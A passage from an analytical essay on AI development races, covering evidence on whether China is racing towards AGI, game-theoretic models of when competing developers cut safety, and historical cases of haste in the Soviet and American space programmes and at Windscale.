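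Chinese regulation also suggests that China may not be racing, but it is weaker evidence. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A government in a desperate hurry might have dropped this rule. But the rule largely serves to control what people read, and it exempts research not offered to the public, so it would barely slow a secret AGI project. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also notes that the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military. But the same was true of most American AI companies until recently, and a government can change that quickly.

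China is clearly competing in a broader sense. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di urges China to use open models and low prices to win over third countries, and the White House wants the world to run on American technology. Anyone who defines the race as a contest for customers and influence, as the American AI Action Plan partly does, can reasonably say that both countries are in it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025 about a race to AGI, thought that no such race had yet begun.

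On the evidence up to November 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese government is not in an all-out race to superintelligence. But it is no longer true that China has little interest in AGI. Several of its leading companies are pursuing it, and the government has started to support the research without making it a priority. The government's position could change within a year or two, and outsiders might not notice at first.

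### Whether to prepare anyway

Christian, a reader of Belfield's essay, objected that it judged the atomic scientists with hindsight, since they did not know what Germany was doing and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Belfield largely agreed. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that retells both of Belfield's main cases, also accepts that the scientists were right to support the bomb project in 1942, given how little they knew. In Glaser's terms, a buildup can be rational even if the threat turns out not to exist.

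An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a German monopoly would have done 100 units of harm, and an American sprint had an 80% chance of preventing it. Suppose the sprint would also have done 20 units of harm, counting both the money spent and the earlier arrival of nuclear weapons. The sprint was then worth starting if the chance of a German bomb was above 25%. At 40%, the expected harm was 28 units with a sprint and 40 without one.

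If American officials had known for certain what Germany was doing before they decided whether to sprint, the expected cost would have fallen from 28 units to 16. That knowledge was therefore worth up to 12 units to them, more than half the cost of the sprint. By late 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, and fear of Germany no longer justified even the remaining work.

The same reasoning gives less support to a sprint towards superintelligence, because the sprint could be far more dangerous. If haste raised its harm from 20 units to 50, a sprint would be justified only if the chance that the rival was racing and would succeed was above 62.5%. Even that threshold is too low if a sprint might persuade a rival who was not racing to start.

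The missile gap is a harder case for those who favour preparing. The United States could have protected its bombers by dispersing them or keeping more of them in the air, which would have made sense whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or four hundred. Similar precautions exist for AI. Protecting model weights better would help the United States if China were racing, and would still keep out thieves if it were not. Repairing flawed software would also be useful in either case. Neither precaution requires developers to build superintelligence sooner.

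Governments can also watch for signs that a rival has decided to race. Belfield suggests checking whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are located, and what the state is funding. For China, a sudden end to open releases would be another warning. Some of these signs are easy to fake or misread, and a project that relied on better algorithms might show few of them.

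A government that starts a sprint as a precaution also needs a way to stop it. Few people left Los Alamos when the German threat ended, and American missile production did not slow when the missile gap disappeared. By then, both programmes had budgets, staff and supporters that no longer depended on the original reason. It would be safer to agree at the start on what evidence would end the sprint, and to let people whose careers do not depend on the sprint judge that evidence.

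## Models of when competition leads rivals to cut safety

A race is far more dangerous if developers skip precautions to save time. Researchers have built models to work out why some rivals would do this and others would not. These models can show that corner-cutting follows from certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real developers.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later researchers have built on it. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and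 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety *s* and its lead over the runner-up Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below, it can expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

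*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1, as in the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win would give it the same payoff (half of 0.4), so it gains nothing by undercutting. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

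The formula gives the safest outcome that can last, but there are sometimes others. At an enmity of 0.5, if the runner-up had already cut its safety to 0.1, the leader would have to cut its own to 0.3 to stay ahead, and neither would then gain by changing its safety level. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss these less safe outcomes.

If two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety of 0 at any enmity above zero, so disaster is certain even if each team minds the other's victory only slightly. The teams keep undercutting each other because even the smallest extra cut in safety wins the race. In real research luck matters too, so a small cut would improve a team's chances only a little, and the undercutting would probably stop sooner.

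Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They assume that each team's capability falls at random between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams |
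|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Such a team gains only a small advantage on average from cutting safety, but it runs the extra risk every time it wins. A team that knows more can tell when cutting safety is likely to be worth the risk. Some models that treat hidden information differently give different results.

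More teams make disaster more likely throughout the table, but extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and the maximum possible capability is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

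Lower enmity always helps, and rivals can lower it by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose every company pledges half and values donated money half as much as money it keeps. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because losing is no longer as bad. The pledge works only if the winner keeps it, and a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to refuse.

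### When unsafe habits spread

Developers may copy whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 teams that race in pairs over many rounds. Safe teams pay for precautions. Unsafe teams skip these and work faster, but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate those that earn more, and sometimes try a new strategy at random.

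When the final prize is close, it is worth far more than the income from each round. Suppose unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of a setback. If a safe team earns 1 against another safe team, the payoffs are roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team earns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team earns** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The prize is worth 2, so two safe teams that share it earn 1 each. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival. It gets the prize 1.5 times as fast, which counts in the model as 1.5 times the value, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it earns 1.2 on average. Two unsafe teams share the prize and earn 0.6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe development spreads through the population, and every team ends up earning 40% less than if all had stayed safe.

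The result depends on *p*, the chance of a setback, and on *v*, the speed of unsafe teams compared with safe ones. Each team earns 1 if everyone is safe and *v*(1 − *p*) if everyone is unsafe, so unsafe development is harmful when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. A team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival earns 0.5 on average if it is safe and 1.5*v*(1 − *p*) if it is unsafe, so unsafe development spreads when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*).

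When *v* is 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. If the chance of a setback is below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves the teams better off. Between 33% and 78%, it still spreads but leaves them worse off, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation there. Above 78%, teams learn to be safe without regulation. In part of the range between 33% and 78%, the teams face a trust dilemma. At 70%, for example, an unsafe team earns 0.9 against a safe rival, less than it would earn by being safe. Unsafe development still spreads because a team loses so much by being the only safe one.

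With more than two teams in each race, the harmful zone grows and the zone where teams learn to be safe disappears, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. Teams that copy their rival's last move barely change these results when the prize is close.

If the prize is far off, income from each round matters more, and safe teams usually do better. The outcome then depends mainly on whether monitors catch unsafe teams, which lose their income for any round when they are caught. Han and colleagues also find cases where teams are too cautious and would earn more by taking risks.

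Those recommendations are based only on what the developers earn. At a speed of 1.5, accepting a 30% chance of losing everything is worthwhile in the model, because 1.5 × 0.7 is slightly more than 1. The boundaries for a close prize stay the same when the competitors share the setback. But if a disaster also killed bystanders, unsafe development would be harmful at a much lower risk.

### One choice or many

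The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which two countries choose between ordinary and accelerated development, gives an exact condition for a prisoner's dilemma. The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. When only one accelerates, the country that holds back still has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

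(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. One country's payoffs are as follows:

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 72 | 67 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 |
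| It holds back alone | 48 | 43 |

When the cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When the cost is 15, the game becomes a trust dilemma, and a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same.

In this model, even a very large cost cannot rule out a race. Both countries bear *c* in full as soon as one accelerates, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate cannot make itself safer by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might instead be greater when both accelerate. If each country that accelerated added its own cost, any cost above 12 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. It therefore matters a great deal whether one reckless developer creates most of the danger or each additional one adds to it.

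Abraham and colleagues also let the countries develop AI over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. If each country sticks to one policy, restraint can last when ordinary development brings in enough before AGI arrives. With a cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, ordinary development must bring in at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must bring in at least 2 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. But ordinary development probably would not bring in more than accelerating, since a faster developer can usually sell better products sooner. Countries that can change policy may also deter each other from accelerating by threatening to do the same, provided they can detect cheating.

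*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose, for example, that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety knowledge grows half as fast as capability can, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead.

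If both firms slow to the pace of safety knowledge, each gives up half of its net growth of 10%, or 5% a year. Two evenly matched firms will therefore not keep to that pace if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. A firm that slows alone gives up half of 20%, or 10% a year, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. When the risk is between 5% and 10% a year, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10%, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not, at least until the rival caught up.

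In this model, restraint is easier when safety research progresses faster, because firms give up less by waiting for it. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh assume firms care only about lost profits. A firm that also cared about the public would accept restraint even when the risk was lower.

### The price of computing power

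Governments can influence a race by raising or lowering the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) analyses a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe. The strength of this effect on safety, written θ, determines the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. The tax can be zero or even negative, as it may be for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that performed well but kept crashing.

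Two other numbers, α and β, measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with computing power. If a developer multiplies its spending on both by *k*, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by *k* to the power α − θβ. A higher price makes developers buy less, so *k* is below 1, and the odds improve only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds for identical developers that can also change how they divide their spending.

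Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a price rise makes developers halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, a developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 50% to 59%. If θ is 0.5, it falls from 50% to 46%, because the loss of safety research reduces safety more than the drop in performance increases it. A tax on computing power could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

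That condition applies when the price rises for everyone, whereas export controls mainly raise it for one country. Jensen and colleagues also study subsidies for a single developer. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. A small one can backfire, even if it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, when the rival cuts its own safety spending to keep up. These findings come from computing many examples, not from proofs. The finding about very large subsidies also assumes that developers want performance only to win. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on that instead of safety.

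### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster three companies would develop AI if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing companies use half their computing power to make AI more capable, and finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set that share at the same level for all three to maximise their combined value, they would use only 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

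The figures for racing companies are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the research share. The model itself explains what would make companies go that fast.

Gan measures a company's hurry by how much risk another month of delay would have to remove before the company accepted it. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the total hazard by 0.25%. For a racing company the figure is 8.3%, which has three parts:

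- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because companies prefer to receive profits sooner. This part is the same under the common rule.
- Shared risk adds 0.50%. A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It therefore demands three times as large a reduction in risk.
- The contest adds 7.5%. Half of the industry's final value is a prize for one company, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

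The contest therefore accounts for about 94% of the extra hurry. But Gan did not measure how much companies want to win. Gan set the contest's strength in the model at the level that makes companies spend half their computing power on research, so the 7.5% is what remains after subtracting the other two parts.

The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is smaller and less certain. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is most of the drop to 6%. If Gan instead starts by making each company count the harm that its own research does to the others, the chance falls to 33%, which leaves less of the drop to attribute to the contest. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every private gain, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm. The contest's share also changes if racing carries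 a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| The contest's share of the extra risk | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Gan removes the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gan removes shared risk first | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk level, shared risk is on average the larger cause. Making the prize smaller would therefore help, but might not be enough if companies still ignored the harm to others.

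Devoting more computing power to safety does not solve the problem either. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, each would find speed less dangerous and raise its research share from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Restraint by one company also achieves little. If only one company cut its research share to 0.06%, its rivals would slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

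The chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of companies. It is 53% with two and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm may prefer to race because dropping out would not protect it from a disaster caused by a rival. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

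The benefit of delay in Gan's model depends on safety research making steady progress in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger. The model's explanation for the companies' speed also fails if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes companies choose the research share that Gan assumes.

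### Conditions for cutting corners

Together, the models suggest that developers are more likely to cut safety under these conditions:

1. Winning is worth much more than coming second. Armstrong and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues and Gan all support this, and it is the best-supported condition. It is doubtful for AI if the lead keeps changing hands and second place stays profitable.
2. Cutting safety makes a developer much faster. Armstrong and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues and Han and colleagues build this into their models. It may be wrong in some cases, since an accident or a public backlash could slow a careless developer down.
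3. Haste carries little risk for the developers themselves. Han and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk makes developers careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the risk, while Han and colleagues' teams simply copy whoever earns more. Real developers may underestimate a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and rush anyway.
4. Developers expect their rivals to rush. This matters most in the trust dilemma described by Abraham and colleagues, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk. Both models have only two competitors, and trust is probably harder to build among more.
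5. There are many competitors. Han and colleagues, Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support this, and so do Armstrong and colleagues in most cases. The result is less certain if a new competitor brings its own resources. When Gan assumes that each company adds its own danger, companies may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises.
6. The leader is only slightly ahead. This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are known, but it depends on small cuts in safety deciding who wins, and other models of relative position disagree.
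7. Computing power becomes cheaper for everyone while better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Only Jensen and colleagues support this, and it depends on the unknown value of θ.

Most of these models also assume that developers know how much each precaution reduces risk. Developers of a new technology may not know this, so a company could drop a precaution that seemed unimportant and cause a disaster without deciding to take a large risk.

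## How the race shaped safety in the Soviet space programme

The Soviet space programme shows how engineers behaved under the kind of pressure the models describe. Many of them kept diaries or wrote memoirs, and they later argued in print about who was to blame. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) draws on this material.

### A divided programme

The historian Asif Siddiqi describes the Soviet space programme of the 1960s as poorer and more chaotic than Western observers believed, with design bureaus fighting each other for contracts. Those observers had assumed that human spaceflight was a top priority for the Soviet state. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik and the first cosmonaut, Yuri Gagarin. Two rival designers, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomey, built missiles and wanted space projects of their own. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, fell out with Korolev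 over fuel, so Korolev assigned the engines for his Moon rocket to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had little experience with rocket engines.

The armed forces were the space programme's main customers, and they wanted missiles and spy satellites more than crewed flights. Designers therefore needed political patrons. One designer, Vladimir Chelomey, had the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whose son worked for Chelomey. But Dmitry Ustinov, the most powerful man in the arms industry, opposed nearly everything Chelomey proposed.

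The Soviet government committed to a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had. It assigned the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomey. Less than two months later, Chelomey showed Khrushchev drawings of a landing rocket to rival Korolev's, and Khrushchev ordered a comparison of the two. The landing was due in 1967 or 1968, around the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Siddiqi thinks this anniversary mattered far more to Soviet leaders than Kennedy's deadline of 1969.

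Nearly all of this was secret. The public did not know Korolev's name while he was alive. His deputy Boris Chertok wrote under a false name, and censors did not let him reveal any technical details. He could not describe the failed Moon programme openly until decades later, in *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011).

### The R-16 explosion

Yangel's R-16 was meant to be the first intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union could deploy in large numbers, since Korolev's R-7 had proved a better space rocket than weapon. On 23 October 1960, the day planned for its first launch, the R-16 leaked propellant badly. Draining the missile before repairing it would have been safer but slower. The commission in charge ordered repairs with the tanks full and postponed the launch by one day. Its chairman was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces.

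Half an hour before the new launch time, about 200 people were still near the pad. Nedelin had scoffed at suggestions that he leave, asking, "Am I not an officer?" A stray command then started the second-stage engine, because the control system had no circuit to block such commands. The flames ignited the fuel in the first stage below. Siddiqi counts 126 dead, including Nedelin, though other counts run from 92 to 165. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and kept to this story until 1989.

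Siddiqi describes great pressure to get the missile into service, because Khrushchev was boasting of missiles he did not have. The arms race with the United States therefore helps to explain why the commission would not accept a long delay. Many retellings also say that Nedelin wanted to launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, but Siddiqi mentions no such deadline. The arms race does not explain the crowd at the pad, since Nedelin could have launched on the same day with far fewer people nearby.

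The race did not always lead to haste. In the same autumn, Soviet leaders approved a plan to put a man in orbit by December, before the Americans could. Korolev's bureau still devoted a section of its plan for the Vostok spacecraft to backup systems, and the programme accepted delays when tests went badly. Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961, after two uncrewed flights of the final design had succeeded. NASA was careful too. After faults in an earlier flight, it added an uncrewed rocket test in March. Alan Shepard, who might otherwise have been the first person in space, flew on 5 May.

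### The Voskhod flights

By early 1964, NASA was preparing Gemini, a two-seat spacecraft that could change its orbit and let an astronaut step outside. Its Soviet counterpart, Soyuz, was far behind schedule. In February, Korolev received an order to fit three cosmonauts into Vostok, which had room for one. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that the order was given because Soyuz would not fly that year and the Americans might pull ahead.

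It is unclear who gave the order. Korolev's deputy Vasily Mishin said it was Khrushchev, while Khrushchev's son said the idea was Korolev's. Siddiqi finds the evidence against Khrushchev weak and notes that Korolev had "an almost pathological desire to be first".

A decree in March called for a crewed flight in the first half of August. Three men in spacesuits would not fit, so the engineers left out the suits. They also removed the ejection seat, which had been the only way to escape a failing rocket just after liftoff. An escape rocket that could have replaced it was not ready, and Korolev went ahead without one, so the crew would have had no way to survive an explosion in roughly the first half-minute of the flight. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the designers, recalled arguing that they should wait for Soyuz. Korolev won the engineers over by promising one of them a seat on the flight,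 which Feoktistov eventually got.

The engineers did add some protections, including a backup braking engine and a small rocket to soften the landing. But they had no spare capsule for testing the landing system, even though factories were making dozens of similar capsules for spy satellites. The bureau's museum held the capsule in which the cosmonaut Gherman Titov had orbited the Earth, so they dropped that one from an aircraft. Its parachute hatch failed to open, and it crashed. A later drop succeeded, as did a one-day flight with mannequins aboard. Feoktistov and two others took off on 12 October, five days after the mannequins landed, and returned safely.

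The next Voskhod was supposed to beat Gemini to the first spacewalk. Kamanin suggested a trial flight with one cosmonaut, but Korolev refused because it would not count as a new triumph. In February 1965, two ground stations simultaneously sent the same command to an uncrewed test craft. Together the signals formed the command to descend, and the craft ended up in the wrong orbit and destroyed itself. Engineers therefore did not see whether the capsule could land safely with its airlock ring still attached. As a substitute, they fitted a ring to a spy satellite, which landed on 15 March. Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov took off three days later, less than a week before the first crewed Gemini flight.

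Leonov's suit swelled so much in the vacuum that he could not get back into the airlock until he let out some of the air. Oxygen then built up to 45% of the cabin's atmosphere, enough for a spark to start a serious fire. Finally, the automatic braking system failed, and Belyayev had to aim the spacecraft by hand. They landed in a forest, far off course. Gai Severin, whose factory had made the suit and the airlock, recalled that the Americans had announced their spacewalk in advance, "so we felt very rushed".

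Voskhod is the clearest case of competition leading to cuts in safety, because the flights had almost no purpose except to get ahead of Gemini. Siddiqi estimates that they also delayed the crewed programme by about two years, which made the next stage of the race harder. The decision to do without spacesuits stayed in place after the deadline that prompted it had passed. Soyuz crews returned to Earth without them until June 1971, when three cosmonauts died because their cabin lost its air.

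### Soyuz 1

By the spring of 1967, no cosmonaut had flown for two years, and NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini flights. May Day was close, and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution would follow in the autumn. The Soviets planned to dock two Soyuz spacecraft in orbit and have two cosmonauts climb from one to the other.

Soyuz was not ready. According to Siddiqi's NASA history, engineers found 2,123 defects in the first flight model, and the parachutes failed in two of seven drop tests. The first three attempts to fly it without a crew also went badly:

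- In November 1966, the spacecraft lost most of its steering fuel soon after reaching orbit. It came down on the wrong path and blew itself up.
- In December, the launch stopped at ignition. About 27 minutes later, the escape rocket fired without warning and set the main rocket alight. The explosion killed one man and destroyed the launch pad.
- In February 1967, the capsule landed on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base, and it sank. The hole would have killed a crew without spacesuits.

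The obvious next step was another uncrewed flight. Mishin, who had taken over the bureau after Korolev's death in 1966, asked those responsible for each system whether it was ready for a crew, and most said yes. In *Fifty years later* (The Space Review, 2017), Siddiqi names three people who objected at different stages, including Ivan Prudnikov, who wanted more tests of the repaired heat shield. All three were outvoted. In March, Kamanin assured the government commission overseeing the arms industry that the flight would succeed, but three weeks later he wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident.

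Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One solar panel failed to open, leaving the spacecraft short of power, and a sensor he needed for steering did not work. Officials cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. When the automatic system failed to start the descent, Komarov lined up the spacecraft by hand, using a procedure he had never practised. He got it right, but the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve tangled with a small parachute still trailing above the capsule, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

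The official inquiry concluded that cabin pressure had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. Some engineers instead thought that factory workers had baked the capsule's protective coating without covering the parachute containers, which left the inner walls rough and sticky. Siddiqi considered this more likely in 2000, but by 2017 he treated it as unproven because some former workers had denied it. Either way, the second spacecraft had the same fault. If the mission had gone to plan, all four cosmonauts would probably have died.

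None of the three objectors had suspected the parachute, but another uncrewed flight might well have exposed the fault. The earlier tests had not done so because the first craft blew up before landing, the second never left the ground, and the hole in the third equalised the pressure. A rule requiring one completely successful uncrewed flight before flying a crew would therefore probably have saved Komarov, even though nobody knew which fault to look for. This is not certain, because at least four drop tests from aircraft had missed the fault.

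Rivalry with the United States only partly explains the hurry. The Americans could not fly in April 1967 because a fire had killed three Apollo astronauts in January. Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* describes Soyuz as an attempt to retake the initiative while NASA was recovering. Soviet officials could have used those months for another test, but they treated them as a chance to catch up. Kamanin told Polish radio that haste had killed the Americans and that his own programme was in no hurry. Mishin said in 1990 that officials had always rushed the engineers. He denied that anyone had approved a system they thought unready, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

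### The legends about Komarov

In popular versions of the story, Komarov knew he was doomed. He supposedly wept with rage as he fell, cursing the people who had built his spacecraft, and spoke by video to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, while American listening posts in Turkey recorded everything. *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, drew on the account of a man described as a former KGB agent, who said that Gagarin had tried to save his friend from the flight.

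Recordings in a Moscow archive contradict much of this. They are missing some transmissions but cover the crucial exchanges with mission control. As The Space Review recounts, Komarov was calm throughout. In one of his last messages he said, "I feel excellent, everything is in order." His main antennas for the final descent were on the parachute lines, so nobody could have heard him once the parachutes had failed.

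Siddiqi has also said that the conversation with Kosygin never took place, according to RFE/RL. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the docking plan dated from 1965, so the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had not suddenly demanded it for the anniversary. Bizony and Doran defended their account in SpaceNews but accepted that the book no doubt contained mistakes.

In the documented version, most of the responsible engineers supported the launch, which contradicts the legend that leaders were to blame for ignoring what everyone else knew.

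### The N1 Moon rocket

Korolev's N1 had the most troubled engines of any Soviet space project. In the first eleven months of 1962, Kuznetsov's team fired an early engine 57 times. It worked properly eight times, failed outright 26 times and vibrated dangerously the other 23. The N1's first stage was designed to use 24 larger engines based on this one, and engineers later raised the number to 30.

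The first stage of NASA's Saturn V had five engines, while that of the Soviet N1 had thirty. If each engine has a 99% chance of working, all five will work 95% of the time, but all thirty will work only 74% of the time. The N1 could keep flying with a few engines shut down, unless a failing engine damaged those around it.

Firing the complete first stage on the ground could have revealed such problems, but Korolev decided not to build a test stand for it, which saved time and money. Each engine could fire only once, so his engineers tested samples from each batch instead of the engines they planned to fly. NASA also took a shortcut by flying all the stages of the Saturn V together on its first launch, but it had already fired each stage on the ground.

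The N1 flew four times, never with a crew, and failed each time. The first launch was in February 1969, after the decree's deadline for a Moon landing. In July, seventeen days before Apollo 11 landed, the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The other two flew in 1971 and 1972, again without a ground test of the whole first stage. By then the Americans had won, so the race cannot be the only reason for skipping that test. The Soviet Union wanted the N1 because of the race, but the rocket's problems had more to do with lack of money and the quarrel with Glushko.

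### The Apollo 1 fire

The Americans also took risks that killed people. On 27 January 1967, fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a launch rehearsal at Cape Kennedy. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. Its hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, and the three astronauts died. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

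Kennedy's deadline probably contributed. More than a year earlier, the director of the Apollo programme had sharply criticised the spacecraft's maker, North American Aviation, for delays and poor workmanship, but work had continued at speed. But NASA had used pure oxygen since its first crewed flights, because it kept the spacecraft simple and light.

NASA's review board published its findings in April, and Congress questioned officials at public hearings. Most of the board's members came from NASA, so it was hardly independent, but the hearings revealed the earlier criticism of the contractor. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air before launch. The next crew flew in October 1968, after a gap of more than 20 months.

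The Soviet response was similar in some ways. Ustinov led a large investigation into Soyuz 1, engineers redesigned the parachute container, and the programme flew several uncrewed missions. The next Soyuz crew also flew in October 1968. The main difference was that nobody outside the programme could check the inquiry. According to Siddiqi, people at the factory who knew about the coating kept quiet to protect themselves. The chief designer of the parachutes lost his job, although the unofficial explanation would have cleared his institute.

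Secrecy may also have kept useful warnings from the Americans. A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961, and the Soviet Union hid his death for 25 years. The news might have made NASA more careful, although NASA had kept using pure oxygen despite oxygen fires in American test chambers before 1967.

NASA was also under pressure to hurry, despite its openness. In December 1968, it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on only the third Saturn V to fly, although several engines had malfunctioned on the second. NASA had changed the mission's plan mainly because the lunar lander was delayed, but it also feared that a Soviet crew might get there first. People usually remember the flight as bold because it succeeded.

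### The Windscale fire

Races outside space have caused accidents too. In October 1957, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its nuclear weapons. The government was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent it, mainly because it hoped that success would persuade the United States, which was ahead, to share nuclear secrets again.

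Because of the rush for bomb material, Windscale had to make tritium as well as plutonium, so staff loaded the reactor with cartridges containing lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. The rush also made managers reluctant to stop production. The reactor's graphite slowly stored up energy, and operators had to heat it from time to time to release that energy safely. In 1957 managers lengthened the interval between these heatings.

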